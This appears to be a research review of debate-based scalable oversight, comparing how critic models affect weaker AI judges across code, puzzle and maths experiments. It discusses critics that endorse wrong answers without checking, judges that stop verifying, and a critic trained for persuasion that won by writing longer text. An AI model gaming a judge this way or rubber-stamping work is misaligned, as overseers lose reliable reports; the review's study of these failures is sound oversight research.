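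The experiments measure the margin by scoring the critic's decisions to agree or disagree in the same way as the judge's verdicts. The published counts of those decisions imply a margin of about 19 points for the larger Qwen pairing, where the judge gained 18.5 points from reading the critic's opening. The corresponding margins and gains are about 18 and 17.7 points for Gemini, about 12 and 14.0 for Opus, about 1 and 2.3 for the smaller Qwen pairing, and about −6 and −1.6 for gpt-oss. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score with a critic was within three points of the critic's own score.

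That close match makes the margin less informative than it may seem, because a judge that adopts the critic's verdicts has to gain that same margin. The experiment's new finding is that three of the judges came close to adopting them.

The debaters were better at checking solutions than at finding them in all five pairings, so this advantage does not predict the split. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems on their own but judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly. However, this compares a debater's checking with its own solving, while the judge needs a critic that checks answers better than the judge does. For example, gpt-oss-120B solved 68% of the programming problems and was right about the proposed answer in 80% of rounds as critic, but the much smaller gpt-oss-20B was right in 83% when it judged the answers alone.

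Oddly, the larger model did worse, and the instructions may have contributed. On code, the critic's prompt included an instruction to agree with reasonable solutions and a warning that it would lose if it disputed a solution the judge found correct. The judge's prompt encouraged more scepticism. The gpt-oss critic endorsed over half of the wrong programs it saw.

The Opus critic also endorsed about half of the wrong answers, but debate still helped its judge a great deal. A critic that misses many flaws can evidently still be useful if the judge would have done worse alone.

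To measure the second condition, Elasky and colleagues had another model read sampled verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges checked in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. In the other two, they checked far less with a critic than without one.

In one gpt-oss round, the critic found a real flaw, but the judge still accepted the program. The proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was zero. The critic identified this input as a failure, although it wrongly said that the program printed 0. The judge then drew up a table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for zero and printed 1. The program contained no such rule, but the judge declared it correct with 99% confidence.

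It is unclear from these five pairings whether both conditions are needed, because neither held for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pairing. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis that fits their results. They also note that both conditions are kinds of capability, so a general difference between stronger and weaker models could explain the whole pattern.

Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, reports that the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong, and concludes that judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Part of that drop must come from the questions, since those the critic gets wrong are likely to be hard for the judge too. But the same judge had done some checking of its own in nearly all the correct verdicts that the reviewing model read. Both findings can be true if the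 judge traces an example or two and then usually reaches the critic's conclusion. In that case, the judge's frequent checking would give little protection against a critic that hasn't looked for flaws.

### One message does the work

The critic's first message accounts for the whole gain. Elasky and colleagues gave judges only the answer and the critic's first message, then compared their verdicts with those from full debates. The two formats produced the same verdict on 99% of the Gemini puzzles, 94% of the Opus puzzles and 96% of the larger Qwen pairing's programs, with no detectable difference in macro-F1. The shorter format also cost about a third as much for the larger Qwen pairing, so they recommend a single round of answer, critique and judgement when a developer wants only one label per task.

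Kenton and colleagues had found something similar in two-sided debate, where cutting the exchange from three rounds to one had no significant effect. On the smaller Qwen pairing, the later speeches changed 104 rejections to acceptances and 28 acceptances to rejections, but macro-F1 did not improve.

This means that the critic's most important search comes before its first message, because in this format it decides whether to agree and writes out its reasons before any exchange begins. A critic that searched thoroughly at that stage and then put little effort into its rebuttals would probably not harm the judge's decision. It is less clear whether a critic that skipped the first search could make up for it later, because the critics here could not change sides once they had committed to one.

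The finding covers only verdicts that judges reach after reading finished transcripts. A developer who trains models in debate might still need rebuttals, because the prospect of a reply could affect what the proposer writes.

### How the baseline changes the gain

The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing depends heavily on how well the judge does without a critic. Elasky and colleagues reused the same debates with a stronger judge, simpler instructions, or both. The stronger judge was Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. The original instructions told the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a program only with a concrete failing input, and lean towards accepting when in doubt. The simpler instructions omitted all four.

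| Judge and instructions | Answer only | Open consultancy | Full debate | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points |

The debate score hardly changes, but the judge scores higher than before without the critic, so the gain from debate shrinks and is no longer statistically significant in the last row. Elasky and colleagues consider 7.3 points the more dependable estimate for this pairing with the smaller judge. About half of the original gain therefore came from instructions that unnecessarily weakened the one-speaker baseline.

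They had tried the simpler instructions because the smaller judge was inventing bugs. In one full debate, the proposer's program was correct and the critic agreed that it was. The judge rejected it anyway, claiming that it would corrupt the end of a list when an index was −1, although the line just above prevented that. Being told to check independently seems to have encouraged the judge to find something wrong. So a critic's agreement doesn't guarantee that the judge will accept a program, at least when the judge has instructions like these.

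With gpt-oss, the simpler instructions lowered the score in all four formats, by 2.4 to 6.9 points, partly because the judge more often failed to put its verdict in the required form. Debate showed no significant gain with gpt-oss under either set of instructions.

These results mean that the same loss of critic quality can look small or severe, depending on the judge, when measured by the share of debate's advantage that remains. Suppose a lazy critic lowered the debate score of the larger Qwen pairing by five points. Debate would keep nearly two-thirds of the 14-point gain, but only about a third of the 7.3-point gain. With the stronger judge, the debate score would fall below the score for open consultancy.

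With the stronger judge, it is also unclear where the margin comes from. Qwen3.5-122B had a macro-F1 of about 0.86 as critic and 0.80 as judge of the answer alone. Ability cannot explain that difference, because the same model played both roles. The roles had different instructions, and a judge who reads a critique also benefits from a second attempt at the problem. Adding a second speaker does not seem to be enough by itself, since a second independent consultant did not close the gap between consultancy and debate.

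### When judges stop checking

On the two pairings where debate brought no gain, the critic's arrival coincided with a sharp fall in the judge's own checking. Elasky and colleagues report these rates for correct verdicts:

| Judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

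The gpt-oss judge tended to do its own checking in consultancy, where it saw only the proposer's argument, and to skip it in debate, where it also had the critic's opinion. The critic agreed with the proposer in four rounds out of five. Some checking appeared in 35% of the judge's wrong verdicts in consultancy and in none of them in debate.

The gpt-oss judge was wrong in 16.7% of rounds when it saw only the answer and in 16.9% after a full debate. Macro-F1 also stayed about the same, which is puzzling if checking matters. The critic was wrong in 20.3% of rounds, so the judge wasn't simply copying it.

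Perhaps the judge's visible checks had never contributed much to its accuracy, so losing them made little difference. The judge may also have kept checking in hidden reasoning that the saved transcripts do not contain. Or the critic's work may have replaced the judge's, and the judge gained accuracy by accepting the critic's sound conclusions but lost about as much elsewhere.

Only the last of these would make a lazy critic dangerous, because the judge would stop checking answers that the critic had endorsed without checking. The proposer was right in 68% of the gpt-oss rounds, so a judge who accepted every answer would fall from 83% accuracy to 68%.

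There is weak evidence that even critics that did search for flaws caused harm. After reading the critic's opening, the gpt-oss judge accepted 4.5 points more of the wrong answers and 0.9 points more of the right ones. Its macro-F1 fell by 1.6 points, with a confidence interval from −3.9 to +0.8, which is compatible with a small loss or none.

The checking rates are somewhat uncertain because they come from a single reviewing model whose labels no person verified, and each rate is based on 51 to 89 transcripts. The fall from 82% to 16% is far too large for sampling error to explain, but a systematic error in how the reviewing model labeled verdicts given without a critic could explain part of it.

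Elasky and colleagues had earlier reported much greater harm from debate. On BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of failing programs after a debate and 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues now attribute this result to faulty tests. One problem asked for a series that included both its first and last day, but the test accepted only a series one day shorter, so programs that followed the wording failed. When they reviewed the benchmark, they flagged 57% of its tasks for defects of this kind. The 90% figure is therefore poor evidence that critics mislead judges, since many of the accepted programs may have been correct.

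### Maths results, and critics from the same family

In June 2026 the team added olympiad-style mathematics for three of the pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge* reports these macro-F1 scores:

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
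| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The post counts the first two pairings as successes, which brings the total to five out of eight across code, puzzles and maths. Debate beat open consultancy on both, but on gpt-oss the judge scored 0.750 from the answer alone and 0.746 after a full debate. The proposer's defence had lowered the judge's score by about seven points, and the debate only restored it. The team read transcripts and found that a one-sided defence led judges into false agreement much more often than the other formats.

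This case complicates measuring how much of debate's advantage a lazy critic retains. If the critic submitted a blank page and the proposer gave no defence, the judge would have only the answer to go on, as in answer-only judging, and should score about 0.750. Debate would then keep its whole gain over open consultancy, even with a blank critique.

On the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's opening raised the score from 0.641 to 0.709. The critic added nothing for the smallest judge, which scored five points lower after the full debate than it did with the answer alone. The post gives no confidence intervals for comparisons with the bare answer, so differences of this size may be partly noise. There is also some doubt about the marking, because a correct final number can hide bad reasoning, which is why Elasky and colleagues had left maths out of their paper, and because the team later had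 to correct many of the labels in one of the three problem sets.

A commenter on the post raised a different problem, that every critic came from the same model family as its judge. Related models may understand each other's arguments unusually well, which would exaggerate the benefit of debate. They may also share blind spots, so the critic misses the same errors as the judge. The team thought shared blind spots were more likely and said it would test critics from other families within days, but the post contains no such results.

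A critic that shares its judge's blind spots would look lazier than it is. It might check an answer carefully and still accept the errors that the judge would have accepted without it. A critic from another model family could then help more with the same amount of searching.

### Critics that searched and critics that did not

None of these comparisons varied how hard the critic looked for flaws. The team's prompts told critics to try the problem independently before using the proposer's answer, list inputs that might break that answer, and work through them one at a time, according to a comment under *When does debate help a weak judge*. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, critics had worked through the problem themselves in 95% to 100% of the cases they got right.

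In 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases where critics wrongly endorsed an answer, they had adopted the proposer's view of the problem. On a puzzle, for instance, a critic might test the proposed grid against the proposer's rule without checking whether the rule fitted the examples. The critic could be lazy, or it could have failed to think of a better rule.

The gpt-oss critic resembles a lazy critic in its effect, since neither gives the judge anything better than the judge already has. But the gpt-oss critic did search for flaws, and its judge largely kept to its own level of accuracy. A lazy critic built from the larger Qwen model would face a judge that follows its critic closely and has good reason to. That judge was right in 78% of rounds from the answer alone and in 89% after reading the critic's opening. If the critic endorsed every answer and the judge always believed it, the judge's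 accuracy would fall to the proposer's 74%. The judge would lose almost five points instead of gaining ten, which is a retained share of about −0.4.

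## Experiments that vary how strong the critique is

An experiment can show how much of debate's gain depends on the critic's search only if it varies the critic and keeps the answers and the judge fixed. Arcadia Alignment did something close to this in 2026, collecting many critiques of the same answer and comparing the effect of a typical critique with that of the harshest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both proposer and critic, and weaker open models judged. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof). The team chose questions that Sonnet got right in more than 5% but at most 60% of eight attempts, to leave room for accuracy to rise.

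### From 50 critiques to one score

Each question had 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the longest format added 20 rebuttals of each critique. That makes more than 52,000 texts per question and costs about $500. The judge read each exchange and answered "yes" or "no". The proposer's score was the probability the judge model assigned to "yes", divided by its total probability for "yes" and "no".

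The team used these scores to calculate how well a more selective critic or proposer would do. A best-of-*m* critic draws *m* critiques of a solution and submits the one that gives the proposer the lowest score. The solution's value is the average of that lowest score over all possible draws. A best-of-*n* proposer then draws *n* solutions and submits the one with the highest value. Proposer accuracy is the chance that this solution is correct. When *m* is 1, the critic doesn't select, so a solution's value is its average score over all 50 critiques.

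Here is a small example, with invented scores for two solutions and three critiques of each:

| Solution | Score without a critic | Scores after each critique | Average | Value with a best-of-two critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The last figure for B is for a critic that draws two of the three critiques, with repeats allowed. It draws the harshest at least once with probability 5/9, so B's value is 5/9 × 0.10 + 4/9 × 0.80, or 0.41. The proposer also draws two solutions and submits the one with the higher value. It misses the higher-valued solution only when it draws the other one twice, so it submits the higher-valued one three times out of four.

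Without a critic, B scores higher and the proposer is right 25% of the time. With a critic that doesn't select, A scores higher and accuracy rises to 75%. Picking the harsher of two critiques widens A's lead from 0.03 to 0.14, but accuracy stays at 75%.

### Picking the harshest of ten

The real results followed much the same pattern. Optimising the proposer directly against the judge lowered its accuracy on LiveCodeBench but raised it by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1. Adding a critic that didn't select among critiques lowered the proposer's win rate and raised its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, and countered overfitting to the judge on Lean. Letting the critic pick the harshest of ten critiques then made almost no difference on any of the three sets. Arcadia Alignment found the same with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet got right only some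 of the time.

A rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, and again it hardly mattered whether the proposer picked its best rebuttal. On Lean, rebuttals raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. The judge had to decide whether a proof would pass the computer's check without being able to run that check, and the prompt forbade the proposer to concede, so the judge may have given too much weight to a confident defence.

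Debate's gains might come from the extra text rather than from the criticism. To test this, the team removed the critic and let the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. This raised accuracy on all three sets. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

On LiveCodeBench, the team also let the judge reason before its verdict, sampling it eight times per exchange to get a score. This changed little, except that the proposer without a critic became more accurate, so the critic added less in this test.

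Arcadia Alignment considers it unresolved whether a better critic helps. A best-of-ten critic submits one of the five harshest of the 50 critiques about 65% of the time, so its estimated effect depends on how the judge reacted to a few critiques per solution. The team computed confidence intervals by resampling questions, solutions and critiques, and the intervals were too wide to distinguish a small gain from none. On LiveCodeBench, the estimated effect of picking harsher critiques was noisy or negative without rebuttals and mildly positive with them. The team suspects that the benefit may appear only on harder questions, or once the proposer has optimised enough to start fooling the ordinary critic.

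### The average of many critiques

A follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post compares two ways of using extra critiques. The judge's scores can be averaged over all of them, which gives a less noisy estimate of each solution, or the harshest critique can be picked. Averaging had a large effect, while picking the harshest had very little, except on LiveCodeBench when the debate also included rebuttals.

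In the example above, averaging always puts A ahead because the average always includes the critique that exposed B. If the judge instead saw one random critique of each solution, A would come out ahead only when B's critique was the one that scored 0.10, which is one time in three. The proposer would then be right about 42% of the time instead of 75%.

In the study's main results, the critic that didn't select was an average over 50 critiques. If one critique in ten finds the bug, about five of the 50 will, and those five lower the wrong program's average. A critic that usually finds nothing could therefore be useful in training, which averages over many rounds, even though it wouldn't help the judge in most single debates. Averaging doesn't help a critic that never searches, because 50 empty critiques contain no more information about the answer than one.

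### Two critiques, each off by one

The overall averages hide large differences between questions. Picking harsher critiques did help on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, which the team attributes to critiques that computed a counterexample. One of its examples, problem arc185_d, suggests that the difference between a strong critique and a weak one may be small.

In this problem, a token starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms, each *M* vertices long, and moves to a random neighbour at every step. The program must give the expected number of steps until the token has visited every vertex. The proposer guessed the formula *N* · *M* · (*N* · *M* + *N* − 1) because it matched the only sample, where *N* and *M* are both 2 and the answer is 20. Two critiques tested the formula on a centre with two leaves (*N* = 2, *M* = 1), where it gives 6.

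Neither critique gives the correct value, and nor does the post, but it is easy to work out. The first step always reaches a new leaf. Let *E* be the expected number of further steps needed to reach the other one. The token goes back to the centre and then moves to either leaf with equal probability, so after two steps it has either finished or returned to where it was. That gives *E* = 2 + *E*/2, so *E* is 4 and the total is 1 + 4 = 5. (The same approach gives 4 + 16 = 20 for the sample, as it should.)

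In the losing critique, the critic counted one step too many, got 6, and concluded that the formula happened to be right here too. In the winning critique, the critic counted one step too few, got 4, and called the formula wrong. The judge gave the program a score of 0.59 after the losing critique and 0 after the winning one.

A critique's effect on the judge is a poor measure of how hard the critic searched for flaws. The winning critique was right that 6 is wrong, but it didn't come from a harder search. Both critiques covered the same three small cases in the same order, and the losing one then covered two more. Best-of-*N* selected the critique whose miscount differed from the formula's result. If the program had been correct and printed 5, the same miscount would have led the critique to reject it.

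### A counterexample that no critic found

On another problem, abc374_e, picking harsher critiques lowered the proposer's accuracy. The task is to find the largest output a factory can afford when each stage of production can use two kinds of machine. The proposer's program decided how many machines of one kind to buy using ternary search, which repeatedly compares two options and discards the part of the range beyond the worse one. This is reliable only if the cost falls steadily to a minimum and then rises. Here the cost can go up and down several times because the factory has to buy whole machines.

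The harshest critique identified this weakness but failed to find an input that broke the program. It tried two, miscalculated three of the seven costs it listed, and concluded that the program handled both correctly. It then asserted that some larger input would break the program.

The program can fail even with small numbers. Suppose there is one stage, and one kind of machine makes 3 units for 5 yen while the other makes 2 units for 4 yen. To make 6 units, the factory should buy two of the first kind for 10 yen. The program compares buying one machine of the second kind (14 yen in total) with buying two (13 yen), rules out buying none, and settles on buying three for 12 yen. With a budget of 10 yen, it therefore prints 5 instead of 6.

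Arcadia Alignment describes the counterexample as out of reach even for the best-of-ten critic. That was true of a critic working by hand with reasoning turned off, but one that could run code would probably have found it quickly by comparing the program with a brute-force search on small inputs. Whether a critic is outmatched therefore depends partly on its tools.

When critiques don't include a counterexample, the harshest is the one the judge finds most alarming. A critique of a correct program may sound just as alarming, which is probably why selecting for harshness did damage here.

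### What the ordinary critic's prompt required

Even the ordinary critic had detailed instructions to search for flaws, so the main result doesn't show that a lazy critic is good enough. On programming problems, Arcadia Alignment prompted the critic to trace the algorithm on small inputs and edge cases, look for misreadings of the problem and off-by-one errors, quote the faulty code, and give a concrete failing input if it could. The critic was also forbidden to concede.

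The study therefore compares one critic told to search for flaws against the most damaging of ten such critics. It doesn't test a critic that skims the program or doesn't read it at all, so the result could still drop steeply at the lower end of the range, even though it is flat at the upper end.

To save money, the team turned off private reasoning for the debaters, so the critic had to search for flaws in full view of the judge. It would often raise several supposed flaws and withdraw them before reaching a real one, and the team reports that by then the judge was suspicious of everything it said. Because a critic can lose credibility by searching in this format, one that firmly stated a single plausible objection might persuade the judge more easily, whether or not the objection was true.

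### More thinking and better tools

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) varied a critic's resources more directly, although without a debate or a weaker judge. The researchers changed how many tokens OpenAI's automatic code reviewer could use and tested it on problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More thinking mostly improved its calibration and reduced false alarms.

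This suggests that a little searching can find many of the problems, but the test favours that result. A problem could enter the test set only if a similar reviewer had already found it, so problems that take a long search are probably underrepresented. The reviewer's performance also fell faster with a smaller budget when a model had written the code, which is the case that matters for debate. These results also suggest that a critic with less thinking time may object more often and with less reason.

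When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and let it run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved its results further.

A critic's instructions can matter as much as its resources. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model review short programs. As in the tree problem, the defective programs passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The model flagged 10 of 56 defective programs in a single reading, and 25 after Dong added a sentence telling it to find what the visible tests did not cover. The model was the same, so a difference in ability can't explain the gap. The result is exploratory, but it may be the nearest thing to a comparison between a critic that stops at the sample inputs and one that keeps looking.

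The increase came partly from the critic objecting more readily. In a larger comparison, the extra sentence raised the share of defective programs flagged by 30.9 points and the share of correct programs flagged by 20.7, so Youden's J rose by only about 10 points. After one round of revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 points higher, but the confidence interval included zero, so it is unclear whether the extra objections led to better code.

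Dong also tested a model that looks lazy if judged only by its verdicts. Over eight readings, it blocked about 4% of the defective programs and 3% of the correct ones. But it could also mark a finding as advisory, and when Dong counted every finding, the model had commented on 59% of the defective programs and 34% of the correct ones. Some of those comments may have had nothing to do with the defect. Still, the findings separated defective programs from correct ones better than the verdicts did, and a judge who saw only "approve" or "block" would have missed that information.

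More effort cannot help a critic when what it sees contains no flaw to find. In Dong's study, the first three model families missed 57 of the 110 defective programs in every reading. Two model raters later judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, the specification didn't settle what the hidden tests expected. A reviewer could check such a program thoroughly, approve it in good faith and still be counted as having missed a bug.

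Giving the critic more tokens may also leave fewer for the proposer. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) divided a budget of 10,000 tokens among writing, running and reviewing code on 15 hard programming tasks. Fourteen of the 15 programs passed when the reviewer received 10% of the budget, and the same number passed at 25%. When review took up most of the budget, almost none passed, probably because too few tokens remained to write a working program. This gives developers a reason to limit the critic's tokens, although the study measures finished programs rather than a judge's verdicts.

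### Flaws that do not exist

A critic that searches more also has more chances to report flaws that aren't there. Researchers encountered this trade-off in early work on AI critics, including a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues and OpenAI's 2024 code critic, CriticGPT. According to Elasky and colleagues, this work found that written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and programs, but that critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were harder to criticise.

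In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check each proof several times and rejected the proof if any check reported an error. In their most efficient version, the model checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, this raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 68% (calculated from their other published scores) to 84%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%.

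Taking a majority vote among the checks changed almost nothing. This seems to contradict the follow-up to Arcadia Alignment's study, where averaging helped and picking the harshest critique did not. The results probably differ because the proof checkers could report finding no error, so even one report of an error was informative. Arcadia's critic had to attack every solution, so an objection by itself gave the judge no information. Averaging the judge's scores shows how well an answer stands up to many objections, while picking the harshest critique keeps only the most persuasive objection. A yes-or-no vote also discards more information than an average of scores.

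The share of reported flaws that are invented depends heavily on the model. Huang and colleagues read a sample of objections to proofs that human graders had marked as correct. They found that 18 of 20 objections from a small Qwen model were nonsense, compared with 4 of 20 from GPT-5-mini. Another 10 of the GPT-5-mini objections identified critical errors that the graders had missed. Some of the apparent harm from searching harder therefore comes from grading mistakes.

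The task description also affects false alarms. When Dong gave a reviewer one step of a scientific program and a description of the whole problem, it flagged 69% of the correct steps, sometimes because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. After Dong rewrote the description to make clear that the step was what needed checking, the reviewer flagged 36% of them. The share of defective steps flagged also fell, from 88% to 73%, but the reviewer became much better at telling defective steps from correct ones.

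Adding critics does not reliably remove invented flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a paper on finding software defects, describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to refute such claims, unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) used a second check on whether the errors reported by a proof verifier were real, which removed many of the invented ones.

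Training can make a critic better at searching for flaws or teach it to win without searching. *ExecuCritic* (2026) reports that a critic with instructions but no special training often predicted that plausible wrong programs would pass, the same mistake a lazy critic would make. Training it against the results of running the code made its predictions more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a critic for persuading a weaker judge. In early runs, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every question because the judge favoured longer text. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. The critic could still reason privately at length, so the limit restricted what it could explain to the judge more than what it could look for.

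*The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) found that adding a critic to an automated search for machine-learning models for tabular data sometimes made the result worse, though the harm tended to shrink as the critic became more capable. The search kept the best model found so far, which protected it against scattered errors but not against errors that consistently pushed it in the wrong direction. If the same holds in debate, a critic that endorses every answer alike should do less damage to the choice between answers than one that regularly raises the same false objection to good answers.

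## Adversarial role or second agent: experiments that try to tell them apart

Adding a critic to a one-speaker format changes four things at once. The models do more computing, the judge hears a second speaker, that speaker may be instructed to oppose the proposer, and an agent other than the proposer examines the answer. A lazy critic still speaks and can still object if instructed to, but it does little computing and examines almost nothing. If most of debate's gain came from the second speaker or the instruction to oppose, a lazy critic would preserve most of it.

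Each explanation calls for a different comparison:

| Possible source of the gain | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| More computation | Give the proposer or the judge the tokens that the critic would have used |
| A second voice | Add a speaker who comments on the answer without having examined it |
| An instruction to oppose | Give the same critic the same budget, and tell it either to attack the answer or to assess it |
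| An independent check | Keep the critic's role and the length of its message fixed, and vary whether it works on the problem itself |

No published study appears to have run all four comparisons on the same answers. The comparisons are also hard to separate, because instructing a critic to oppose may also make it search harder. One added sentence seems to have had that effect on Dong's code reviewer.

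### More computation

Arcadia Alignment's test, which gave the proposer the critic's token budget for extra thinking, suggests that computation explains only part of the gain. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) offers another comparison, although it studied when to trust a model's answer and had no separate judge. It used GPQA Diamond, which contains 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

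In one method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each question eight times, and the answer counted as reliable only if all eight attempts agreed. In the other, Sonnet answered once and split its case into three to five claims. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then challenged the claim it found weakest and continued until it accepted or rejected the answer. The answer counted as reliable only if Haiku accepted it and Sonnet had not changed it.

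Sampling one model eight times, with no opponent, sorted the answers about as well as a second agent did, using eight calls per question instead of about six. The samples were unanimous on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. When Haiku had to challenge at least once before accepting, its reliable group covered 65% of the questions, and 89.9% of those answers were right.

The two methods caught different errors, though. Twelve of the unanimous answers were wrong, and Haiku's challenges kept eight of those (two-thirds) out of the reliable group, along with 27 of the 130 unanimous answers that were right (about a fifth). Twelve errors is a small number, but the challenges excluded wrong answers much more often than right ones, so they seem to have supplied information that further samples from Sonnet did not.

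### One model in both roles

Sedoc and colleagues also removed the second agent but kept its role. Sonnet wrote both sides of the exchange in a single response, first defending an answer and then challenging it. Without a rule requiring at least one challenge, it accepted its own answer every time, even though it had not been instructed to be a lazy critic.

With the rule in place, Sonnet's self-examination let through about 20 of its 42 wrong answers, going by the published percentages. Haiku, under the same rule, let through about 13 of 40. Having a separate agent may have helped, but the difference is small enough to be chance. It could also have arisen because Haiku was another model, didn't share Sonnet's working, and had more turns.

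A comparison of two sets of instructions for Haiku is more informative about the adversarial role. When Haiku was free to accept at once, it let through about 24 of 46 wrong answers, compared with 13 of 40 when it had to challenge first. Having to challenge also reduced the share of right answers it let through, from 84% to 73%. Requiring opposition made Haiku stricter and somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But it also roughly doubled the number of calls, so computation and opposition increased together.

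Neither the role nor the second agent helped when Haiku couldn't assess the answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, 15% of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right, compared with 22% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Haiku lacked ability here rather than effort, but a lazy critic's approval could mislead in the same way if the critic objected only to what looked familiar.

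### A second adviser who ignores the first

The experiment closest to adding only a second voice comes from Elasky and colleagues. On their two Qwen pairings, they had two consultants each write a program for the same problem and defend it without seeing the other's work. The judge then gave a verdict on each program. The macro-F1 scores were as follows:

| Debater and judge | One consultant | Two consultants | Difference in points (95% interval) |
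|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 | +2.1 (−1.5 to +5.6), p = 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 | −5.6 (−9.2 to −2.2), p = 0.003 |

On the larger pairing, debate had gained 14 points over a single consultant, far above the top of this interval, so more advice of the same kind evidently can't account for that gain. On the smaller pairing, debate had gained nothing, so the second consultant had no gain to reproduce, but the loss there suggests that a second speaker can make a weak judge worse.

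That loss is less certain than its p-value implies. The single consultant scored 0.694 in this comparison but 0.741 in the main results for the same pairing, a difference nearly as large as the loss. Plain accuracy fell by 2.4 points (p = 0.087). Elasky and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary and did not repeat them on the grid puzzles.

The larger problem is that the second consultant never commented on the first one's program. It only gave the judge another program and defended that. A lazy critic gives an opinion of the program being judged without having done the work to support it. A judge might be much more willing to rely on "I have reviewed this program and it is correct" than on a defence of some other program. The two-consultant test therefore doesn't show how a judge would respond to an unsupported review.

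The set of answers also changed, because the two-consultant score includes verdicts on the second consultant's programs, which may have been easier or harder to judge than the first's. A cleaner experiment would score only the verdicts on the first consultant's programs, with and without the second consultant's contribution.

Debate's gains in this study also came from a critic that was free to agree, so they didn't require forced opposition. Elasky and colleagues describe this critic as closer to a verifier than an advocate. But they didn't test the same critic when it had to object, so their results don't show whether forced opposition would have helped or hurt.

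### Cooperation instead of opposition

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, kept two advisers and changed how they interacted. The questions were hard multiple-choice ones from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam. The adviser pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

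For each pair, the researchers kept only the questions on which the two advisers independently gave different answers and one of them was right. This left 620 cases. In the debates, each adviser defended its first answer for five rounds. In disagreement resolution, each adviser read the other's reasoning, listed the points on which they conflicted, said who had the better case on each, and then kept its answer or switched to the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns.

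Averaged over the three question sets, two judges and two pairs of advisers, accuracy was as follows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Cooperation beat debate by 12.9 points on average, and in 10 of the 12 combinations. But debate was easy to beat, because it did no better than chance. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who tossed a coin between them would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution in turn scored slightly lower than taking the stronger adviser's first answer.

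The two consultants who argued separately are a useful control because they also had five turns each but did not respond to each other. They did better than the debaters in 8 of the 12 combinations. With these weak judges, letting the advisers attack each other's arguments seems to have hurt more often than it helped. But the judges' instructions also differed between the two formats, which may explain part of the difference.

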